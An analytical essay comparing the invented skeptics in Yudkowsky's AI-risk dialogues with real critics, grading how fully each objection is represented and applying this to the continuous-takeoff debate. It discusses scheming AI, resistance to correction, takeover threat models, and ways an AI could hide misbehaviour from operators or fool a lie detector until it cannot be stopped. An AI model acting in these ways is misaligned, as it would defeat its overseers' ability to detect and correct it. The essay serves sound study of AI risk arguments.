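# Do the skeptics in invented AI risk dialogues make the objections that real critics make?

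## Background: the AI risk argument, the dialogues and the critics

The AI risk argument is that people are on course to build machines far more capable than themselves without knowing how to give those machines the aims they intend, and that human extinction is the likely result. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He has made the argument in essays, interviews and a book, and unusually often in invented dialogues in which a worried character answers a doubtful one.

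An obvious weakness of these dialogues is that one person writes both sides. A reader who finishes one thinking that the skeptics have little to say has seen only the objections Yudkowsky wrote for them. Many people have published objections in their own names, including some who have spent their careers on AI safety. We can therefore compare the invented skeptics with the real critics to see which objections both make and how faithfully the dialogues present them.

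### The standard argument

The argument has no agreed text. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, wanted to answer the people who think their company's work will destroy the world, and found no standard argument to answer. They settled on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, as the nearest thing to a canonical case. They also complained that the book never lays out its premises cleanly. A reconstruction might go like this:

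1. Unless someone stops them, companies will build AI that outperforms every human at almost every mental task.
2. Training does not fix what such a system aims at. It shapes how the system behaves during training, and many different aims fit the same behavior.
3. A system that capable will pursue whatever aims it has effectively, and almost none of the aims it might have leave room for people.
4. Nobody can correct the first serious failure, because by then the system is strong enough to prevent correction.
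5. So humanity loses, and probably dies.

The book's thesis, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full, is that if anyone anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone dies. The authors do not say that this must happen, and they want governments to prevent it. But they regard loss of control as the default, not an unlucky accident, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

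The critics who matter most to the comparison object least to premise 1. They disagree with Yudkowsky more about the pace of takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, which might take days or decades.

The argument depends much more on premise 2. Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behavior line by line. They start with a large neural network, score its outputs, and adjust the numbers inside it in whatever direction would have raised the score. They repeat this procedure, called gradient descent, an enormous number of times. Developers train a language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, first to predict text and then to follow instructions, without ever writing an aim into it directly.

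Yudkowsky and Soares, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, describe several ways an AI can depart from what its makers intended. The programmers may misjudge what they are really training the AI to do. The AI's motives may differ from the ones they trained for. And once the AI has more power, it may satisfy its motives in a new way. Yudkowsky and Soares's favorite comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favored human ancestors who left descendants, and nobody who knew only that would have predicted ice cream. Researchers call an AI system misaligned when its aims differ from those its makers intended. If premise 2 is right, training ordinarily produces misaligned systems.

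The online *Resources for Chapter 4* of the book lists, among the questions that the chapter takes up, whether training would remove bad aims, since a system with the wrong aims ought to do worse. Gradient descent works on scores, so it can remove a wrong aim only where that aim lowers the system's score in training. An AI that behaves helpfully because it cares about people may score the same as one that behaves helpfully for some other reason. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, also on the book's website, grants that developers can train an AI to seem friendly in conversations like those in its training, but doubts that the friendliness would be deep, or would last once the AI had invented new technology and had options that it never had before.

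Premise 3 makes one claim about how a powerful AI works and another about its goals. Yudkowsky expects the system to choose actions by their expected effect on the world, in pursuit of a stable goal, which might be called consequentialist cognition. As Barnett and colleagues summarize the book, the AI kills every human as a side effect of pursuing objectives that have nothing to do with humans. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is an easy call that those objectives will not suit people, and they illustrate this with a parable about intelligent aliens who care a great deal about the number of stones in their nests. In a passage that *IABIED misc discussion thread* reproduces, they remark that most species would not choose a civilization in which every home holds a large prime number of stones, because there are so many other things to want. Similarly, they argue, the things people happen to value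 are a small fraction of what a powerful AI could want.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that premise 4 separates AI from cars and airplanes, which engineers made safe by watching them fail and fixing them. They divide history into a period when the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist having its goals changed, and a later period when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas have to work in the second on the first attempt.

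Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to be corrected, retrained or shut down by its makers. A reliably corrigible AI would make premise 4 false, since its makers could keep fixing it however strong it became. A scheming AI behaves well in training, or while it thinks people are watching, in order to pursue other aims later. Scheming would make the problem in premise 4 much worse, because the AI's makers could learn very little about the second period from good results in the first.

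The argument depends on every premise, and critics dispute different ones. People who think that AI progress is continuous mostly dispute premise 4, because gradual progress would give engineers many chances to notice problems. People who think that AI cognition is messy dispute the first half of premise 3. The good behavior of current language models is, on its face, evidence against premise 2. Critics who demand testable predictions are asking what reason anyone has to believe the premises, which they can do while granting that every premise might be true.

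### Yudkowsky's dialogues

The earliest two dialogues are about computer security. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Yudkowsky, 2017) is a conversation between Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable Internet, and Coral, a computer security professional. Amber doesn't see why security needs to be a separate subject, and Coral explains at length. MIRI published the piece on its blog on 25 November 2017 and the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a day later. In the sequel, Amber asks about a very novel kind of system that may come under hostile pressure and has no best practices yet. The parallel with AI is easy to see, but Amber is more a pupil than an opponent and says little about whether AI will kill anyone.

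MIRI published *The Rocket Alignment Problem* in 2018. The dialogue is set in an alternate world where people have airplanes but neither calculus nor a theory of orbits. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which shares MIRI's initials. Alfonso has read speculation about spaceplanes that attack cities or turn on their own engineers under the influence of evil spirits, and he assumes that Beth's institute worries about the same thing. Beth instead worries that nobody knows how to aim a rocket so that it arrives at the Moon, since pointing the nose at the Moon does not work. The rocket stands for a powerful AI, the Moon for the outcome its makers want, and the spirits for the malicious robots of newspaper articles.

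Much of the conversation is about a problem Beth's colleagues are trying to solve, which is how an ideal cannon could fire a ball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso keeps asking what this has to do with spaceplanes, which nobody proposes to fire out of cannons. The cannonball problem stands for the abstract mathematics MIRI was then working on, and the dialogue is largely a defense of that work. Alfonso is mainly skeptical of the research program and only secondarily of the danger, which limits what one can conclude from the objections he doesn't make.

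*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, from December 2021, has no allegory. It is about whether the brain's computing power can be used to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the breadth of a human mind, will arrive. In the first scene, set in 1988, the real roboticist Hans Moravec presents the forecast from his book *Mind Children* that supercomputers will match the brain's roughly 10 trillion operations per second by about 2010, and that strong AI should arrive around then. By Yudkowsky's reckoning, supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive on schedule. A character named Eliezer, who thinks like the real Yudkowsky of 2021 but doesn't know about later events, replies that the date also depends on how well people understand intelligence and how much computing power a given level of understanding requires, and that nobody knows either. He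 is willing to predict that AGI will come eventually, because human brains show that the problem has a solution.

The invented skeptic in this scene is Chris Humbali, who introduces himself as the cousin of Pat Modesto, a character in an earlier Yudkowsky dialogue called *Hero Licensing*. Humbali argues for humility and keeps asking Eliezer what happens if he is wrong. When he suggests that general intelligence might require simulating a brain neurotransmitter by neurotransmitter, a "Modern person" interrupts to ask whether this is an obvious straw argument that nobody would ever have made. Moravec and Eliezer both shout back that people would have made it. Yudkowsky evidently anticipated that readers might raise the same objection to Humbali. Later scenes move the dispute to the present and to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research.

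None of these characters could have pointed to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The remaining dialogues all come after it.

In *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* (March 2024), a Spokesperson for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated is selling an investment run by Bernie Bankman. Everyone who has withdrawn their money after two years has received 144% of what they put in, or 20% growth a year, and the Spokesperson asks the audience to trust that record over any theory about what Bankman is up to. An Epistemologist answers him. A Scientist half agrees with the Spokesperson and asks better questions, and a Listener joins later. Bankman's hidden honesty or dishonesty corresponds to the hidden aims of an AI system, and his record of payments corresponds to the AI's good behavior so far. The Epistemologist even uses the word "scheming" for the possibility that Bankman is dishonest. Comparing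 AI to a swindle inclines readers against the Spokesperson before the argument begins, because they already know how pyramid schemes end.

The fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), which covers premise 2, contains a dialogue between two aliens observing Earth from above. It is roughly 800 words long by Barnett and colleagues' count. The aliens try to predict the results of evolution, and they stand in for people who try to predict what training will produce. The same chapter has a longer set of scenes about an invented company, Galvanic, and its AI, Mink. In *The end is nigh*, The Spectator's reviewer noted that every chapter opens with a parable, traced the habit to Yudkowsky's past as a writer of fan fiction, and thought the argument urgent but not well developed.

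### The reversal in *On Fleshling Safety*

*On Fleshling Safety*, the longest piece with a skeptic in a leading part, came out a month after the book and runs to about 23,000 words. Yudkowsky added a note asking readers to take it as nonfiction in a fictional frame. It imitates the style of *The Cyberiad*, Stanisław Lem's comic stories about two robot inventors. Klurl and Trapaucius are immortal machines who work as "Constructors". Long ago, Trapaucius released a simple self-replicating chemical on a lifeless planet to see whether anything intelligent would evolve. When he last checked, 20,000 years ago, the planet had humans with stone handaxes and bows and arrows. The machines call them fleshlings.

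Klurl is alarmed, and the two set off for Earth at once. On the way they argue, first about what the fleshlings can do and then, at much greater length, about what they want. The practical question is whether to use expensive fuel to raise the ship's shields. Klurl thinks the fleshlings may have nuclear weapons by now and may not want to obey. Trapaucius finds both ideas absurd and expects the fleshlings to hand over most of their precious metals as soon as they learn who made them.

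A reader has to hold the allegory upside down. The machines stand for people, and the evolving humans stand for AI. Yudkowsky prints no key, but most of the correspondences are plain enough:

| In the story | In the argument about AI |
|---|---|
| The machine race | People, AI developers above all |
| Fleshlings (evolving humans) | AI systems |
| Natural selection | Training by gradient descent |
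| The fleshlings' inability to multiply 64-bit numbers | Simple tasks at which language models fail |
| Nuclear weapons | Abilities that would make AI dangerous to its makers |
| "Ignition," a machine child's sudden leap to adult intelligence | A fast takeoff |
| "Korrigibility," a machine child's built-in acceptance of its parents' corrections | Corrigibility |
| Fleshling children who often obey their parents | Language models that usually follow instructions |
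| Trapaucius's demand for precious metals | A situation unlike anything in training |
| The fuel for the ship's shields | The cost of taking precautions |

Trapaucius plays the skeptic who says that AI could never become dangerous when he says that fleshlings could never build a nuclear weapon. He also takes an obedient child as proof of korrigibility, much as a skeptic might take a polite chatbot as proof that its makers have succeeded. Human readers know from the start that he is wrong about nuclear weapons, and can guess that he is wrong about korrigibility too.

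The reversal does not hold throughout. When the machines reach Earth, it is roughly the present day and humans have their own language models. The machines kidnap a young woman, Karissa Sivar, and train a crude lie detector on her by ordering her to answer sums correctly or incorrectly. She fools it, having thought for years about how an AI might get past such tests. She thinks the tests that researchers ran on Claude Opus 4, a language model made by Anthropic, were too weak to have worked on her. In these scenes a human stands for an AI under examination, while real AI systems exist in the background. By the end the humans represent humans again. They rush to build a superintelligence, but a device that Trapaucius unknowingly buried in a mountain billions of years earlier destroys the surface of the planet before they finish.

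### Simplicia and Doomimir

Zack M. Davis published three short plays between October 2023 and June 2024. In the second, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, which is about 3,000 words long, Simplicia Optimistovna returns to ask Doomimir Doomovitch more questions. He thinks the world is ending and doubts that an Earthling can learn why. The third, *The Standard Analogy*, appeared on 3 June 2024.

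Davis uses no allegory, and his characters discuss GPT-4, Claude and published experiments on neural networks by name. Simplicia uses an older term, "deceptive alignment," for what most people now call scheming, and she accepts that it could become a real problem. She fits only loosely among the invented skeptics, because their authors reject their doubts and Davis does not obviously take Doomimir's side. She is useful mainly for comparison, because she shows what a skeptic in a dialogue can know and say.

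There are ten dialogues, counting the one with aliens in the book. Yudkowsky wrote six alone and one with Soares, and Davis wrote the other three. Any gaps in the invented skeptics' objections are therefore mostly gaps in Yudkowsky's writing, and it would be a mistake to blame everyone who worries about AI for them.

### The critics

Yudkowsky has also argued with real people. In late 2021 MIRI arranged a series of long written exchanges, mostly on the chat service Discord, and published them with very little editing. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022) is the open discussion that closed the series, and it lists Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah among the participants ready to take questions, along with Yudkowsky and Soares. By March 2022 Yudkowsky had heard these three at length, so if the dialogues of 2024 and 2025 omit any of their views, the reason cannot be that he didn't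 know those views.

All three have worked on AI safety. While at OpenAI, Christiano helped develop methods for training language models on human feedback, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Ngo has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Shah is a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. They think misaligned AI could be catastrophic, but they disagree with Yudkowsky about how likely this is and about some of the steps in his argument.

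They also disagree with him about how to think about the future. In that closing discussion, Shah described keeping a probability distribution over many possible futures, and could not see why anyone would aspire to reason from a single "mainline" story. Christiano said that his way of thinking was quite different from Yudkowsky's, and that he thought Yudkowsky was overselling his. Soares made the fair reply that people who talk in loose probabilities can lose track of whether their hopeful assumptions fit together, and he asked Shah to describe at least one hopeful future in full detail.

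Quintin Pope is an alignment researcher too. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he replies segment by segment to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. Pope works on shard theory, an attempt to understand how values form in people and to guide a similar process in AI. He thinks human values form by fairly simple means, not very different from those of current AI training. He mostly argues that Yudkowsky has not shown current methods to be hopeless, and does not offer a new technique that would solve the problems Yudkowsky raises.

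Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008 over whether a single AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, and he has doubted it ever since.

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that works toward automating human labor, so they have an obvious commercial interest in the debate. They are the most dismissive of the group and compare Yudkowsky and Soares's method to theology. They do take seriously the problems that existing systems show, such as flattering users or exploiting flaws in how training scores them, but they deny that these problems are grounds for expecting extinction.

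## What counts as leaving an objection out

An author can leave an objection out by never mentioning it. Less obviously, a character may state the conclusion of an objection without the reasons that make it worth answering, or may spend the whole dialogue on a poor objection while a better one is never raised. Philosophers who study fallacies have named several of these faults, and the names apply fairly well to dialogues.

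### Straw men, weak men and hollow men

Attacking a straw man means distorting what an opponent said and then refuting the distortion. Talisse and Aikin identified a new form of the fallacy in *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006). As Brian Ribeiro explains it in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008), the arguer misrepresents the strength of the opposition in general by choosing a relatively weak opponent to criticize, even if everything the arguer says about that opponent is accurate.

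Scott Aikin and John Casey, in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), call this the weak man. In their example, an advocate of local food gives several independent reasons for eating it. A critic refutes only the claim that it saves fuel, then calls the whole movement ludicrous. The critic may well be right about the fuel but hasn't answered the other reasons. Aikin and Casey also describe the hollow man, a silly position that the arguer makes up and attributes to an unidentifiable opponent, often with the words "some say."

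An invented skeptic such as Alfonso or Trapaucius is a hollow man if no identifiable people hold the views that Yudkowsky gives the character. Every invented skeptic looks like a hollow man at first, because the character is nobody in particular. If Moravec and Eliezer are right that people would have made Humbali's argument, it is neither a straw man nor a hollow man. It could still be a weak man, because almost every bad argument has been made by somebody.

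Weak-manning comes in degrees. The economist Bryan Caplan's scale, reproduced in *what are the limits of the weak man*, runs from criticizing a viewpoint for a foolish position that no adherent holds, through positions that some or many hold, to one that most hold. An author who answers what most opponents say has done little wrong, so the case against the dialogues depends partly on how common weak objections are among real skeptics.

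Answering a weak argument can also be useful. *Don't Feed The Trolls* defends the practice when it clears away poor arguments that many people accept, and notes that philosophy teachers could hardly do without it. Aikin and Casey think it becomes a fallacy when the arguer uses the easy win to close the discussion early or to suggest that the other side isn't worth taking seriously. Yudkowsky's dialogues are partly lessons, and a reader who starts out agreeing with Trapaucius could learn a good deal from Klurl. The lesson becomes a problem if that reader concludes that skeptics have no better arguments.

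A reader who knows only the dialogue will have trouble noticing a missing objection. Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, quotes Aikin and Casey's observation that arguers usually aim straw men at onlookers, not at the opponent. According to an article quoted in *The weak man*, the weak man works only on people who don't know the other side's best arguments. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, conclude that the only way to detect a straw man is to know the correct representation. A reader therefore has to read the critics to find out which objections Trapaucius fails to make in *On Fleshling Safety*.

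Aikin and Casey call the opposite mistake the iron man. Their example is a television interview in which the Republican politician Eric Cantor denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. The interviewer knew that Reagan had. A blogger defended Cantor by pointing out that tax rates were much lower at the end of Reagan's presidency than at the start. This claim was more defensible than Cantor's, and it made the interviewer look ill-informed even though she had been correct.

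Anyone who compares the dialogues with real critics can distort the comparison by strengthening the arguments on either side. Strengthening a critic's published argument makes Yudkowsky look as if he dodged it, and strengthening a character's lines gives him credit for answering an objection he never wrote down.

### Caplan's test

Caplan also proposed a test that is useful for judging an invented skeptic. Paul Krugman, another economist, had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but that conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Writing for Econlib (2011), Caplan suggested checking this with an ideological Turing test, in which a person tries to pass for someone whose views they reject, much as a computer tries to pass for a human in an ordinary Turing test. Caplan would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would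 question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would take the same test among five libertarians.

A dialogue represents the opposing view fairly if its skeptic states that view as clearly and persuasively as its proponents do, so that a real critic would accept the character's speech as their own.

Caplan's chat-room test is an imperfect fit for dialogues because it measures whether people can imitate their opponents, not whether they choose to. Yudkowsky might pass for Christiano, Ngo or Shah in a chat room and still choose to write a skeptic like Trapaucius. A speech that no critic would endorse is therefore a fault in the dialogue but only weak evidence that Yudkowsky misunderstands the critics. He also writes the questioners, so they need not press a skeptic on the points where a critic would have more to say.

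Caplan also wanted to compare people in the same field. He would not fault Ayn Rand for being unable to explain Keynesian economics. By the same reasoning, it would be unfair to expect Alfonso, who mostly doubts the value of a research program, to speak for everyone who doubts that AI is dangerous.

### Five grades and a date rule

An author can treat a given objection in any of these ways:

| Grade | What happens in the dialogue |
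|---|---|
| Absent | No character raises the objection. |
| Mentioned | A character states the objection but gives no reasons for it. |
| Weakened | A character argues for the objection but lacks a premise on which the real critic relies. |
| Full strength | The character has every premise on which the critic relies, and the critic could accept the speech as their own. |
| Not yet available | Nobody had made the objection when the author published the dialogue. |

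A critic relies on a premise if the critic's conclusion doesn't follow without it. Under this test, a character's manners don't affect the grade. Trapaucius is vain and drinks too much gallinstan, an intoxicant he invented, but a vain character can still make a complete argument. Losing the debate doesn't lower the grade either. An author who believes an objection fails can write a scene in which it fails, as long as it is the objection real critics make.

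The last grade exists because a dialogue can't leave out an objection that nobody had made yet. Alfonso shouldn't be marked down for ignoring ChatGPT, which was released after his dialogue was published, but Trapaucius's dialogue came out later and doesn't have that excuse. We use the date of publication rather than the date of the setting because the writer chooses the setting. Humbali can't cite anything later than 1988 in his scene, for example, but Yudkowsky chose that year. General principles of reasoning, such as the principle that a claim about the world needs evidence, were available to all the characters.

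Whether a dialogue leaves out an objection and how good that objection is must be judged separately, because an author may leave out a bad objection without misleading anyone. Judging how good an objection is includes identifying which premise of the standard argument it would defeat if it were correct. One successful objection would keep the argument from establishing that humanity probably dies, but it would not show that AI is safe.

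The objection also has to hold up against the best available reply, which may not be the one in the dialogue. Yudkowsky and others have often answered the same objection elsewhere, sometimes better.

### Alfonso asks for a proof

An exchange early in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, on MIRI's website, is a convenient test of the grades. Alfonso tells Beth that wind and weather make it impossible to plot an exact course to the Moon. He suggests aiming the spaceplane at the Moon, going up, and having the pilot adjust as necessary. Then he asks, "Can you prove that a spaceplane aimed at the moon won't go there?"

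Beth says no. Realistic calculations are extremely hard because they have to account for air friction and the movements of other celestial bodies. But her colleagues have tried drastically simplified problems, with no atmosphere and rockets that fly in perfectly straight lines, and even those calculations strongly suggest that pointing the rocket's nose at the Moon won't get it there. She adds that the complexity of the real world doesn't make the Moon any easier to reach.

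The closest real objection comes from Barnett and colleagues, who demand testable predictions. They rely on a premise that Alfonso lacks, which is that observations can't support a theory that would fit whatever engineers observed. A critic with that premise would ask Beth for a forecast rather than a proof. The critic would want to know what she expects the next few rockets to do, and how her forecast differs from that of an airplane engineer who thinks she is worrying about nothing.

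Admitting that she has no proof barely hurts Beth's case, because nobody can prove such things about real rockets. The question about the next few rockets would be harder for her to answer, so the objection gets the grade "weakened". The date rule doesn't change the grade. Alfonso couldn't have used what Barnett and colleagues say about recent AI systems, because they published their essay seven years after the dialogue, but he could have asked for a prediction.

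Alfonso's later lines make it less likely that a real critic would accept his part in the dialogue. He tells Beth that there is no point in pretending mathematics can give absolute guarantees about spaceplanes. Soon afterward he wants such a guarantee from her, a proof that no rocket with steering fins will reach the Moon, whatever he tries.

Another careful reader might grade the exchange higher. In ordinary conversation, "can you prove it?" often means "why should I believe you?" If Alfonso meant it that way, he asked for evidence and Beth gave him what she had. Near the end, Beth also says that a proposal that only feels as if it might work has roughly a 0% chance of steering a rocket to the Moon. Alfonso asks whether uncertainty automatically means failure and says that this is starting to sound paranoid. His question is a good one, because Beth can't prove that his rocket will miss,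 yet she treats the lack of a convincing plan as near-certain failure.

Counting Alfonso's objection as full strength seems too generous. A reader could argue for it by putting these lines together, but Alfonso never does so himself, and supplying the connection for him would be iron-manning. His demand about every possible rocket with fins is also hard to read as a casual request for reasons.

A reader could also decide that the line about the pilot is the important one. Alfonso returns to it later, when he proposes keeping the Moon in the viewports and steering back if the ship goes off course. This is an objection to premise 4, that nobody can correct the first serious failure. Beth replies that steering fins may stop working at great heights, so a pilot could correct a good course but not rescue a bad one. When Alfonso asks why, she puts off answering.

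One reader of the dialogue wrote a speech that Alfonso might have made at this point. In this version, Alfonso says that the first few rockets may well miss, and some may fall back and hurt people, but early airplanes crashed too, and engineers learned from the crashes. Beth then has to answer that the first rocket to go very high and miss will destroy the Earth. Yudkowsky's allegory has no counterpart to this answer, although premise 4 depends on it.

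On this reading the grade is again "weakened", but the missing premise is that early failures will be survivable and will teach engineers something about later ones. The choice of reading affects the strength of the objection more than the grade. A demand for proof would defeat none of the five premises, since each could be true without a proof. A demand for evidence would not show any premise to be false, but it could lower a reasonable person's confidence in all of them. If pilots can steer back, premise 4 is false and the argument fails.

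### Who decides how the story ends

Readers of the rocket dialogue know that a rocket pointed straight at the Moon will miss it, so they know Beth is right before she speaks. One can fairly complain about this, but it doesn't mean the dialogue leaves out an objection. A dialogue could include every premise that the best critic has and still have events prove the skeptic wrong.

Readers argued about this in the comments under *On Fleshling Safety*. One thought Klurl is right only by coincidence. The story never explains why stone handaxes and bows should worry him more than a beaver dam or a spider's web. His guesses come true because Yudkowsky knows how human history went.

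This reader wrote a parody in which one character fears that a random process will produce the number 8,888,888,888. A second character gives increasingly unhinged reasons why it won't, and then it does. The parody's point is that an author can discredit any rule of thumb by finding a known exception, having one character apply the rule to it, and having another scoff.

Another reader answered that Klurl mostly isn't predicting anything, only saying that Trapaucius has no grounds for ruling things out. Klurl defends himself the same way in the story when Trapaucius complains about never getting an exact forecast. The defender conceded that Klurl's examples match real history to a very unlikely degree, but thought Yudkowsky had picked them because readers would recognize them as real counterexamples. The objector replied that Klurl acts on his fears, and that people will naturally treat the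 outcome as an illustration of the argument in a story that Yudkowsky asks them to take as nonfiction.

The defender is right about the debate over nuclear weapons. Trapaucius claims to have several impossibility proofs, and a single possible route to a bomb is enough to refute them, even if Klurl doesn't think that route is likely. Klurl also doesn't need a forecast to justify raising the shields if the loss he fears is large enough compared with the fuel used.

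In the debate over what the fleshlings want, though, Klurl does more than deny certainty. He argues that korrigibility is only one of a great many mechanisms that could make children sometimes obey their parents, so the fleshlings probably have a different one. This claim about probability corresponds to premise 2. It may be a good argument, but the plot can't support it, because Yudkowsky could as easily have written a planet of korrigible fleshlings. The objector's complaint is valid against any reader who becomes more confident of premise 2 because of what happens to Trapaucius.

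## The objection that AI progress is continuous

If AI improves gradually, its makers should be able to fix it one version at a time, as engineers did with cars and airplanes, and premise 4, that nobody can correct the first serious failure, looks doubtful. But the objection needs more than gradual progress. It has three premises:

- AI systems become more capable without large jumps.
- Weaker systems show the faults that stronger systems will have.
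- Repairs that work on weaker systems also work on stronger ones.

Gradual progress isn't reassuring by itself. An AI might become dangerous slowly while hiding its faults, or its makers might find that each fix stops working once the AI becomes a little more capable. People who expect continuous progress have mostly argued that AI will improve gradually. Only some of them have also argued that there will be warning signs and that fixes will keep working.

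### Hanson and Christiano

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design might overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson replied that most progress comes from many small innovations across the economy. Firms copy, buy and sell these innovations, so a project that shared nothing would fall behind, and a project that traded would help others advance too. This supports the premise that AI progress is continuous, but Hanson was arguing mainly about whether one project could end up with all the power, not whether engineers would notice misalignment early or know how to fix it.

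Yudkowsky said in 2021 that deep learning had scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than he had described when arguing with Hanson. He took this as a sign that reality can be more extreme than his arguments require. But the progress came from several large companies that spent heavily and borrowed each other's methods, which looks more like the economy Hanson described than like a single project getting far ahead on its own.

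According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Christiano later revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of an invention is easier to make than the invention itself. Somebody will therefore build a slightly worse AGI before anybody builds the real thing, he argued, and it will already transform the world. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

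Researchers mean very different things by a slow takeoff. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, compares two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Christiano calls it slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

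An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, while the world economy usually grows about 3%. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore bring the fastest growth in history, and Bostrom might well call it moderate. Christiano concludes that extremely powerful AI will arrive in a world where strange things are already happening and people are probably already alarmed. This partly supports the warning premise, because alarmed people look for problems, but it is little evidence about whether they could fix the problems they found.

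### The exchange in 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about the essay in an online chat. Yudkowsky agreed that powerful systems have weaker precursors, and gave the example of the first nuclear reactor. An hour before physicists in Chicago started it, they had a pile of uranium and graphite that could almost sustain a chain reaction. But earlier nuclear experiments had produced hardly any power.

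He objected to the inference that a precursor with 95% of the technology would have nearly as much effect on the world. Chimpanzees, he said, have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but far less than 10% of the human effect on the environment. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added only a little to earlier AI methods but broke the trend in how well programs played Go.

Christiano had already answered the point about chimpanzees in his essay. Evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas developers try to make every AI system useful, so usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He argued that natural selection got from chimpanzees to humans with relatively few new genes, so some small change in design greatly increases general ability, and AI developers may come across it too.

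The AlphaGo example didn't persuade Christiano either. When he and Yudkowsky talked six days later with Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, he still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been. The chimpanzees seem to show that a sudden gain in ability is possible, which is a problem for anyone who treats the growth premise as certain. Christiano doesn't, and a single case from evolution is weak evidence about how likely developers are to produce such a gain.

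Yudkowsky made better points about the warning and repair premises. He argued that an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would still expect its operators to catch it, so it would do nothing suspicious until it could hide everything. Its makers would then see no gradual increase in bad behavior, even if its ability to hide had grown smoothly.

He also imagined an early, weak system that avoids some of the actions its operators would object to. He thought the operators would most likely congratulate themselves on having such a good AI. If they recognized the danger and tried to fix it, they would fail, and somebody else would go ahead anyway. He didn't expect public alarm to help much, given how slowly governments had moved during Covid-19.

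In another conversation that month, Yudkowsky described how training could remove the warning signs of a problem without fixing it. Suppose an AI plots openly because it hasn't yet realized that it should hide its plotting, and its operators train it until they no longer see any. Either the training has changed the AI's goals or the AI has learned what the operators are looking for, and the two results look the same from the outside.

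The two men didn't resolve the dispute, but they did find something to bet on. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a participant, apparently Christiano, suggested one reason such disputes are hard to settle. Yudkowsky believes that strong regularities hold across almost all possible futures, so he finds a hopeful scenario improbable if it breaks one of them. His opponent thinks the same scenario is unlikely only in the way that every detailed scenario is.

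### Trapaucius and Alfonso

Early in the journey in *On Fleshling Safety*, the characters argue over whether humans could have got from bows to nuclear weapons in 20,000 years. Trapaucius points to data from recording devices he left on a nearby moon, which show that humans took about a million years to get from fire to bows. At some point, he says, one ought to draw straight lines and "postulate continuous rather than discontinuous changes."

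Klurl answers that sudden leaps are ordinary, because every machine child "ignites" on reaching adolescence, when it rewrites its own mind and gets far more computing power to run it on. Trapaucius objects that humans can't inspect or edit their own brains and never get bigger ones. Klurl accepts this but thinks it shows only that humans would speed up less abruptly, by handing down ideas such as mathematics and hypothesis testing. Klurl thinks they could still get from bows to bombs in twenty thousand years.

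Trapaucius then reveals that human brains run about ten million times slower than machine minds, so those 20,000 years equal about three months of machine thought. Klurl complains that Trapaucius could have mentioned this earlier. But the slower speed also means that humans got as far as they did with far less thought than Klurl had supposed, and he keeps worrying.

Klurl can win this argument without assuming a sudden jump, which is a strength of the dialogue. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff could learn from it that gradual progress can still be quick.

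However, Christiano couldn't accept Trapaucius's speech as his own. Trapaucius gives a poor version of the growth premise by treating continuous growth as growth at a constant rate. Christiano expects growth to accelerate, from one doubling in four years to one doubling in a single year. Trapaucius also concludes that nothing much is going to happen, while Christiano concludes that AI will change the world enormously even before anyone builds a superintelligence.

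The warning and repair premises are missing altogether, and the setting makes them hard to raise. Trapaucius left behind a species with bows and returns to one with thousands of nuclear missiles, and no machine has dealt with the humans in between. A gradualist in his place might have said that the machines should have visited every century. They would have seen when humans first refused an order, and could have worked out how to change this while humans still had only bows. Klurl would then have had to explain why lessons learned from humans with bows would fail once humans had nuclear missiles. He may have had a good explanation, but he never has to give it in the dialogue.

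Trapaucius comes close to the warning premise once. After they arrive, he says that he detected the humans' radio waves immediately, so the humans could never have taken him by surprise. But radio waves show what humans can do, not whether they will obey. Oddly, Klurl does more than Trapaucius to provide for warnings, by leaving a satellite in orbit to raise the alarm if humans start to build weapons that could threaten the machines.

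The grade for *On Fleshling Safety* is "weakened." The date rule doesn't excuse the two missing premises. Barnett and colleagues published their essay a month after the story, but Yudkowsky had discussed both premises with Christiano four years earlier and thought he could answer them.

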